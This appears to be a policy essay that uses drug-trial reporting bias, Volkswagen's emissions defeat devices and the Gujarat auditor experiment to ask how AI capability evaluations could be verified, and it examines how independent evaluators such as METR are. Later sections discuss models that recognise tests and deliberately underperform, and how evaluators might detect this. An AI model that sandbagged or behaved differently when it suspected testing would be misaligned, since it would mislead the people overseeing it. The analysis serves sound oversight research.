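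Public registration gives outsiders some of the same protection. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors announced they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law required registration for many trials and a public database of results. Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues report over $5 billion in uncollected fines, and say many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

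After the trial, the FDA normally receives patient-level data (a record for each participant) as well as the averages. Its statisticians can re-run the company's main analysis and try others, for example by treating patients who dropped out differently. This can expose a calculation error or a conclusion that depends on one convenient choice of analysis, but not a side effect that a doctor never wrote down.

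Inspectors visit some trial sites to compare the records with what happened there. The FDA inspected about 1% of sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, according to Office of Inspector General figures cited in Applied Clinical Trials' *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007). The Office noted that federal regulations don't require these inspections and that the FDA's centres decide when to order one. If the FDA had picked 1% of sites at random, a trial with 12 sites would have had about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of at least one being inspected. The chance is presumably higher for a trial that will decide an approval, since the agency chooses which sites to inspect.

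The share of sites inspected has probably not risen much. By 2022 the FDA had 89 inspectors for an estimated hundreds of thousands of sites, and no target for the share they should visit, according to a BMJ investigation covered by Medical Xpress (2022). A 2024 audit by the GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of inspections had fallen since 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Inspectors also did not finish about 30% of one common type of inspection on time.

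### Europe's move towards raw data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied much more on the company's own analysis. EMA (2022) said its clinical assessments were based mainly on company summaries and study reports. Companies that did send individual patient data usually sent it as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse. The law already allowed European regulators to ask for usable data, but they didn't routinely receive it.

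In July 2022 the EMA launched a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data in a structured electronic format. It planned to cover about ten applications over two to three years, and had included five by December 2023. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that, of the participants who responded to a survey, 83% saw some added value for assessing drugs and 93% for choosing which sites to inspect. Regulators said they could resolve some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. They also found that they needed more people trained in statistical programming and other specialist skills.

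This is encouraging but weak evidence. The survey recorded opinions, and a company with something to hide would probably not have volunteered. The pilot's most useful finding for other fields may be that participants thought detailed re-analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks. The EMA therefore suggested simple checks for every application and deeper ones for selected cases.

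The agency has since extended the pilot and accepts new participants "until further notice", according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Routine submission may follow, with 2028 given as the target in the title of Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. The EU reached political agreement on a new pharmaceutical law in December 2025, and in April 2026 HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* described formal adoption as imminent. The main regulation would apply two years after entering into force, which fits the 2028 date. A 2024 draft from the Council of the EU required raw data only when the authority asked for it, so regulators may still have to decide which companies to ask.

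### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

The FDA knows about every trial a company runs to win approval, so researchers can compare its files with what doctors read in journals. Turner and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in 2008 and for four newer ones in 2022. They counted a trial as accurately reported if a journal article reached the same overall conclusion as the FDA. Effect size here is the difference between the drug and placebo in standard deviations.

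| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| All trials accurately reported | 54% | 73% |
| Negative trials accurately reported | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The older antidepressants looked about a third more effective in journals than in the FDA's data, and the newer ones about a fifth more effective. The exaggeration varied widely among the older drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect size in the FDA's data was 10% lower than in journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% lower for nefazodone.

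Journals published the two positive trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, but none of the five negative ones. A doctor who read every article would have seen two successes out of two, while the FDA saw two out of seven. This is partly defensible because most of the unpublished trials included doses below the 40 mg used in the successful ones. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs as a group disappeared. But a doctor would still want to know that the other trials had failed.

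Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, were published only as a single article that combined them and reported a positive result. The article did not use the planned method for handling dropouts. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the results from the planned method, the effect was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the drug might have had no effect.

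Reporting improved between the two groups, but registration may not be the only reason, since lawsuits and bad publicity had also made the old practices less acceptable. The comparison also covers just four newer drugs. The problem hasn't gone away. In the November 2026 post *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy, a doctor who spent over 200 hours on the records, argues that a leading psychiatry journal presented that trial as a clear success.

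The pattern extends beyond antidepressants. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, included 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on most standard measures of quality, and did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may get more favourable results by testing more promising drugs or by comparing their drugs with weaker alternatives. A reviewer who only checks whether a study followed good methods could miss a weak comparison.

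### Study 329

In 2001 a psychiatry journal published Study 329, a trial by the company that is now GSK. The article presented the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, as safe and effective for adolescents. The trial had randomly assigned 275 adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, a placebo, or an older drug called imipramine.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed the trial according to its original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The differences were not statistically significant, and paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo was well short of the 4 points that counted as meaningful under the protocol.

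These figures matched those in the company's internal report. The company had calculated the planned outcomes correctly, but its report and the article also included four outcomes that were not in the protocol. Only those four were significant. GSK's predecessor said it had added them to an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for proof of this but never received it.

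Extra outcomes make a false success more likely. The internal report tested 28 of them. If a drug did nothing and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

Measures of depression overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

The harms were a different kind of problem, because here the counts themselves changed:

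| Paroxetine group, 93 patients | Journal article | Company's internal report | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The re-analysis found suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 2 of 87 patients in the placebo group. The company had recorded most such events as "emotional lability", and the article left out adverse events that affected fewer than 5% of patients. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions without knowing who had taken which drug. They acknowledge that other reasonable coding choices would give different numbers, and that people who join a project like this may already distrust the original.

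The team also had difficulty getting the records. GSK provided about 77,000 pages of patient forms, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in practice one person had to do the work. The team therefore checked the forms of only 93 patients, mostly those who had dropped out. It found 23 adverse events in the paroxetine group that GSK hadn't copied into its summary, and at least 1,000 pages were missing.

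The re-analysis did not end the dispute over the article. GSK had already agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion over charges that included promoting the drug for adolescents, but it told the re-analysts that the article was not false or misleading. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, after a critic sued the publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit, and the journal was still reviewing the article in April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

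### Four years to get the Tamiflu reports

Researchers with no power over a company can wait years for its data. Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications, and the UK alone spent more than £400 million. Much of the evidence that it prevented complications came from a 2003 analysis of ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, most of which had never been published in full. In 2009 Cochrane reviewers asked to see the trials. That December Roche promised full study reports, but it didn't deliver the complete set until 2013.

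The 2014 Cochrane review of 20 Tamiflu trials found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The next year, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues analyzed patient-level data from nine trials and did find fewer hospital admissions. A foundation with money from Roche paid for their work, but they also concentrated on patients with confirmed influenza, while the Cochrane team counted everyone who received treatment. Both choices are defensible. Access to the data didn't end the dispute, but it let people see what the two sides disagreed about.

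### What AI evaluators could borrow

Registration would be easy to apply to capability evaluations. Before testing a model, a developer could record how it will run and score the test, and what result would change its conclusion. It could deposit plans for weapons-related tests with a government institute instead of publishing them. Someone outside the company needs to hold a copy, and nobody outside OpenAI held one of its internal thresholds for gpt-oss. A registry would also reveal tests that a developer started but never reported. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a complete list.

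A registered plan shouldn't stop evaluators from improving their elicitation halfway through. In a drug trial, a statistically significant result on an unplanned outcome may well be due to chance, but a model that does something dangerous on an unplanned attempt with a better harness has still done it. Evaluators should therefore take unplanned successes seriously and be more suspicious of unplanned changes that lower the score.

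A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a trial that is too small or careless often hurts its case. But an AI developer that wants to release a model usually hopes to find that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and a small or careless test makes that finding easier to get. The harms data in Study 329 are therefore a better parallel for AI evaluations than the efficacy data. Incomplete records and vague labels made paroxetine look safer, just as unrecorded successes or overly strict grading could make a model look less capable.

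Transcripts are the equivalent of the patient forms, and a checker needs them for the same reason. They are also much easier to search. Le Noury and colleagues reviewed about a third of the patients' forms by hand, whereas Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after its cyber incidents. An outside evaluator could search all the transcripts from a test in the same way, but only if it could run its own software on the developer's records. A remote viewer that shows one transcript at a time would have the same problem as GSK's desktop.

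The EMA's division of effort would also suit AI evaluations. An evaluator could run simple automatic checks on every test a developer reports and save detailed re-analysis for results close to a threshold.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators rely on re-analysis partly because trials are hard to repeat. Recruiting the 275 patients in Study 329 took almost three years. By contrast, repeating AISI's cyber challenges would cost a few thousand dollars, although building them and preparing the model cost more. AI evaluators therefore have much less reason to accept the developer's data without repeating the test. The exception is a study of how much a model helps *people* do something dangerous, such as laboratory work. Because that is a trial with human participants, a checker may have to rely on its records, much as a drug regulator would.

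Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Study 329 put every tablet in an identical bluish-green capsule so that patients and doctors couldn't tell which treatment was being given. An evaluator can similarly keep graders from knowing which model produced an answer, but hiding the test from the model is much harder. GPT-5.5 often suspected a test in Apollo's samples, and the transcripts of those cases can't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't. Even careful re-analysis can't fix this, and re-running the same test might only trigger the same suspicion.

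The largest difference is that the regulator can refuse approval. The FDA gets protocols and patient data because a company that withholds them can't expect to sell its drug in the United States. AISI and its US counterpart depend on agreements that developers enter voluntarily, so their position is closer to that of the Cochrane reviewers who waited for Roche. But the FDA's power mainly gets information for the FDA itself. When it approved vilazodone in 2011, it had the results of all seven trials, while doctors who relied on journals knew about only two.

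## What does vehicle emissions testing show about self-certification?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) re-runs a sample of car manufacturers' emissions tests every year, but it failed for years to notice that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The first warning came in 2014 from a university team that had measured emissions from three cars in ordinary traffic.

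### Self-certification before 2015

A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States without an EPA certificate. To get one, it sorts its vehicles into groups with similar engines and emission controls, then tests the version in each group that it expects to pollute most. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates a road, while the driver follows a published schedule that sets the speed for each second. The main schedule lasts about half an hour.

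The EPA then re-tests about 15% of the groups, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*. It chooses two-thirds of these at random and the rest because of factors such as new technology or a result close to the limit. A car that fails twice gets no certificate. If the EPA picked 15% of groups independently each year, a group that needed a certificate seven years in a row would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.85⁷) of at least one re-test.

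In the 1970s the EPA also began ordering tests of cars straight off the assembly line, without notice. These checks were fairly few, but they made manufacturers much more careful. The companies were soon testing about 100 times as many cars as the EPA audited, and by the mid-1980s failures were rare. The EPA later shifted its effort to cars already on the road. In 2007 it tested 142 of them, and nine failed.

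Those tests followed the same procedures as the original certification. They could reveal a false figure, an unrepresentative prototype or a part that wore out early. But a car that ran its emission controls properly only during the standard test would pass every time.

In Europe, the manufacturer chose a technical service, such as a private testing company, and paid it to run or witness the approval tests. The manufacturer could seek approval from any EU country's authority, and that approval was valid across the Union. According to Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil*, the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourgish authorities later told the European Parliament that none of them had checked how cars performed outside the approval test or enforced the ban on defeat devices, which had been law since 2007. A defeat device is a design feature that weakens a car's emission controls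 in normal driving without a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but its summary draws on the authorities' own answers.

### How the cars recognised the test

In a 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted how its engineers had responded to a new US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. In 2006 they were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the limit and still build a car that enough people would buy. The engineers therefore adapted a software idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary.

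The software compared the car's movement with the published test schedules. If they matched, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a mode that cut NOx much less. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs were steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure.

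Audi's larger 3.0-litre diesels had a similar device, which saved AdBlue, a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. Because the cars used less AdBlue, they could have a smaller tank and more trunk space, and drivers could go further between services. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added the check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

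The EPA knew that manufacturers might do this. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) lists cases going back to 1973, including one in 1974 in which Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. The EPA increased its standard test schedules from one to five, partly to make them more like real driving. But manufacturers could read all five in the regulations, so Volkswagen's engineers could program for the added tests too.

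### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The project cost about $69,000, according to slides by team member Thiruvengadam (2019). The team fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them on set routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's Air Resources Board (CARB) also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The table shows average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, for which the legal limit was 0.043.

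| Test | VW Jetta | VW Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles area | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| City, San Diego | 1.48 | 0.68 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, the team measured NOx emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 times the limit for the Passat. In the hills, the Jetta emitted nearly 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory.

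The team had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. On the Passat, the team's portable equipment and CARB's laboratory instruments gave NOx readings that agreed to within about 10%. Each road test also began with a warm engine, so emissions should have been lower than in the standard laboratory test, which includes a cold start.

The BMW stayed near the limit on most routes, which showed that ordinary driving didn't have to produce results like the Volkswagens'. But even the BMW emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, so a high reading on the road wasn't proof of cheating. Carder later said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a three- to fourfold difference between road and laboratory emissions would not surprise the team.

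Thompson and colleagues suggested engineering reasons for the Passat's results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a strategy of injecting less urea, and didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were working as intended. Because they had tested only three cars, they warned against drawing conclusions about diesels in general.

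### What made Volkswagen admit it

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests of its own and asked the company increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen set up a task force to answer them, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap. The company kept offering explanations and supposed fixes through the first half of 2015.

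In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi responded on March 24 with a presentation that left out the defeat device. CARB relied on this false answer and approved the cars the next day.

Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script that would have kept the defeat device secret at an August 19 meeting with CARB, but an employee there ignored instructions and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted on September 3 that the company had used a defeat device. Two weeks later, the EPA accused the company of installing it in roughly 482,000 cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

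Without the road tests, regulators would have had no reason to question the company. But the measurements alone were not enough to make the company answer honestly. It held out for more than a year and confessed only when it risked losing a year of American sales.

By then regulators also knew to test cars on unusual schedules designed to expose defeat devices. In November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with 3.0-litre engines this way, and that both behaved like the cars with smaller engines. The Touareg also failed a standard certification test, so the old method could catch some cheating cars. Volkswagen at first denied that the larger engines had any forbidden software, but Audi admitted on November 19 that they did. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the U.S. Department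 of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

### Tests that manufacturers can't predict

The EPA gave its Inspector General three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and didn't seem to need special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the law required it to. And the EPA had re-tested cars using only standard test schedules. The last reason matters most, because Volkswagen's software would have detected those schedules even if the agency had re-tested every diesel on the market.

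In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. It now varies the standard test schedules, invents new ones and measures some cars on the road, without telling manufacturers which methods it will use. This "special testing" helped it find another suspected case, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

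In 2018, the EPA Office of Inspector General judged the new controls effective but found weaknesses. The EPA had no written procedures for special testing, which made the testing easier to drop when money was short. Staffing had stayed flat since 2012 while certificate applications grew. The EPA had also made little systematic use of data collected by others. Roadside sensors in Colorado had picked up Volkswagen's unusual emissions before the West Virginia study, but nobody noticed until investigators looked back at the data.

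European officials had known about the gap before the scandal. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process. The problem also went well beyond one company. Powertrain International's *Dieselgate. The European Court of Auditors gave its opinion* reports that several countries re-tested cars after the scandal and found that almost all diesels approved under the two latest EU standards, Euro 5 and Euro 6, significantly exceeded the NOx limits, some by more than ten times.

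The EU made road tests part of the approval process. It also adopted Regulation 2018/858, which lets the European Commission test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, and fine manufacturers. Countries now have to test cars already in use, according to a 2019 briefing paper by the European Court of Auditors. The Commission can also review the work of national authorities, so an approval from a lenient authority may still be checked.

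It is less clear how much the gap between official and real emissions has narrowed. The auditors described the reforms but did not assess whether they had solved the problem. They warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests and that high costs could limit independent testing, according to Parlement.com's *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*. The first emissions limits for road tests were also looser than those for laboratory tests. Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea* notes that Green members of the European Parliament had objected to the correction factors that allowed this.

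In the United States, the Inspector General wrote in 2018 that the gap had tended to widen over time as manufacturers tuned their cars to the standard schedules. In 2017 the West Virginia team reported further road tests in which average NOx was 3 to 20 times the limit. These findings mostly concern cars designed before the reforms, so they are poor evidence about newer ones, but they do show that regulators became better at finding cars that pollute more on the road.

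The American system is still based on self-testing. According to the EPA website in 2026, manufacturers supply the fuel economy data and the agency confirms about 15% of results. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Motor Vehicle Emission Standards Reconsideration*, a 2025 proposal, would stop requiring manufacturers to measure or report greenhouse gases from new vehicles. It would keep the rules Volkswagen broke, which cover NOx and similar pollutants. In Europe, the next standard, Euro 7, was due to apply to new types of car from November 29, 2026, and requires cars to monitor their own emissions in use.

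### Defeat devices and models that recognise tests

An outside evaluator who re-runs an AI developer's test is in much the same position as the EPA's laboratory before 2015, because a model that recognises the test can deliberately underperform in both the developer's run and the evaluator's. Like a car programmed to cut its emissions during testing, such a model looks safer in the test than it is.

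The West Virginia team learned more because it compared the same cars under different conditions and checked that its instruments weren't causing the difference. An AI evaluator could similarly give a model the same task framed as an exam and as ordinary work, with the same tools and token budget. A much lower score on the exam would suggest that the model was deliberately underperforming. The Jetta's gap was so large that testing three cars was enough to raise suspicion, but if a model scores 40% on one version and 55% on the other, the difference may only mean that one wording was easier.

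New questions may not be enough either. Volkswagen's software looked for particular schedules, so an unfamiliar schedule could expose it. But a model may recognise the general style of a test even if it has never seen the questions. GPT-5.5, for example, often suspected that Apollo was testing it. An evaluator who writes 200 new virology questions in the usual multiple-choice format has not changed the test's most obvious feature.

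Evaluators also can't list every clue a model might use to recognize a test. A car's software reads a limited set of sensors that engineers chose, but a language model could pick up on anything in its instructions, such as a file name or an implausibly neat scenario. However, a model's reasoning trace sometimes includes a suspicion that it is being tested, which gives AI evaluators a kind of record that the West Virginia team didn't have for Volkswagen's cars.

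"Ordinary conditions" are also harder to define for a dangerous capability. A diesel car emits NOx on every trip, so anyone who measures its emissions on the road for long enough will find the problem. Most people never ask an AI model for help with a pathogen, so a million normal conversations might reveal nothing about whether it could provide that help. Records of ordinary use are more informative about cyberattacks and automated research, because everyday programming resembles the work that causes concern. For biology, the evaluator would have to build a realistic situation, which the model might still recognise as a test.

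Unpredictable tests are harder to repeat and compare. Regulators use fixed schedules so that different laboratories can repeat a test and compare cars fairly. The EPA now uses both kinds, and AI evaluators probably should too, with fixed tests for comparisons and unannounced variations to catch models that behave differently when they recognise the fixed ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

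Anyone can buy or rent a car and measure its exhaust. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission, and Volkswagen couldn't edit the team's report. An outside team can also test a public AI model, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards turned off. Outsiders will therefore mostly find problems of this kind after release. Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars in the United States since 2008, more than five years before the study.

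The people who wrote Volkswagen's software also knew what it was for. Engineers had discussed it in meetings and emails, so regulators could get the explanation by pressing the company hard enough. During training, an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer might not know. A threat to delay the model could make the developer investigate, but the developer could disclose only what it found. Its first explanation might be honest but wrong, as Anthropic's early account of its models' break-ins seems to have been.

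American emissions law sensibly doesn't require proof that anyone meant to cheat. The Inspector General explains that a defeat device is illegal even if it results from a poor design decision or a misunderstanding of how parts of the engine interact. A rule for AI could likewise depend on whether a model performs differently when it detects a test, without requiring proof that someone wanted it to.

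Car manufacturers also have to disclose and justify every feature that changes how the emission controls work. AI developers could similarly be required to report any evidence that a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. But Volkswagen left its software out of its applications, so someone would still have to run tests that could prove the developer wrong.

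## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a developer has a reason to avoid findings the developer would dislike. If the developer pays it, it may want another contract. If it works for free, it still needs access to the next model, and it may lose its standing as an expert if companies stop inviting it in. The car emissions scandal can't show how much this dependence matters, because American regulators ran their own tests and missed Volkswagen's software, as did the European testing firms that carmakers chose and paid.

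Better evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors for a randomly selected half of a group of factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out.

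Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each factory an auditor at random, so it couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
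- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they weren't competing for the same work.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings were most accurate, judged by the backchecks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

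Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at factories under the old system. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and was now more likely to hear about them.

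Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found much the same effect when they compared each of these firms' work under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when their terms changed, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment shows the effect of the whole package but not of any single part. Treatment factories got assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and the new fee was nearly double the usual price. Other evidence from the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from a randomised comparison.

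Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor for a good report. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have to skip some. Gujarat therefore doesn't prove that central funding works by itself.

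The researchers also caution that the result may not apply to other industries, though the conflict of interest exists elsewhere. They cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with those from an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

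In Gujarat, a backcheck measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, so it could show that an auditor's number was wrong. A second evaluator can check an AI model's score in this way if it gets the same model and test. But it can't check a judgement about a capability threshold so directly, and paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion might only encourage them to guess that opinion.

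There is also no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as some auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Pressure from a developer is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which findings to pursue or which redactions to contest.

### How independent is METR?

METR doesn't take payment from companies for its assessments. It says donations fund it, and that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. Some free use seems unobjectionable, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, but free use for METR's other research is closer to a gift.

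METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." Gyges was responding to Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators such as METR in AI companies, which Amodei compared to supervisors who work inside banks.

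Gyges argues that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, which Gyges considers far too few to watch a company that employs thousands. METR's free use of models is also worth a great deal of money, even if METR would never resell it.

The argument about donations is more indirect. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have also invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but Gyges notes that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects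 that this money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges considers this the least serious objection, but it may be the most important, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with a large endowment and no friends at Anthropic. In its account of its Frontier Risk Report, METR said it contested fewer redactions because it needed good relationships, which supports this concern.

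The best evidence on the other side came seven weeks after Gyges's post, when METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the early warning threshold and disclosed the company's heavy redactions. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But this is only one case, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. Outsiders also can't see which criticisms METR considered and dropped.

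In a statement excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, or had meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Gyges credits METR with candour, but thinks it should have corrected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little, and readers would learn more from it than from a general assurance.

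### Written rules about conflicts of interest

Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators in October. It said they need expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. It said they also need independence, meaning they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial requirement, but it can't do most of its work on Anthropic without the company's cooperation.

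Accenture's position is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That may be true, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. On the day of that announcement, AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter with stricter conditions. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company, which would probably exclude Accenture.

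The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, and calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. More than 200 people have signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and it is one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI, so evaluators are partly writing their own rules in this letter.

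The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out several gaps in the standard. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By contrast, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

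This gap has already affected METR's reports. METR answered "No" to the employment question for its assessment of Anthropic, although a team member had been discussing a job there. The answer was correct as worded, and METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the report. A staff member who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in that report's checklist.

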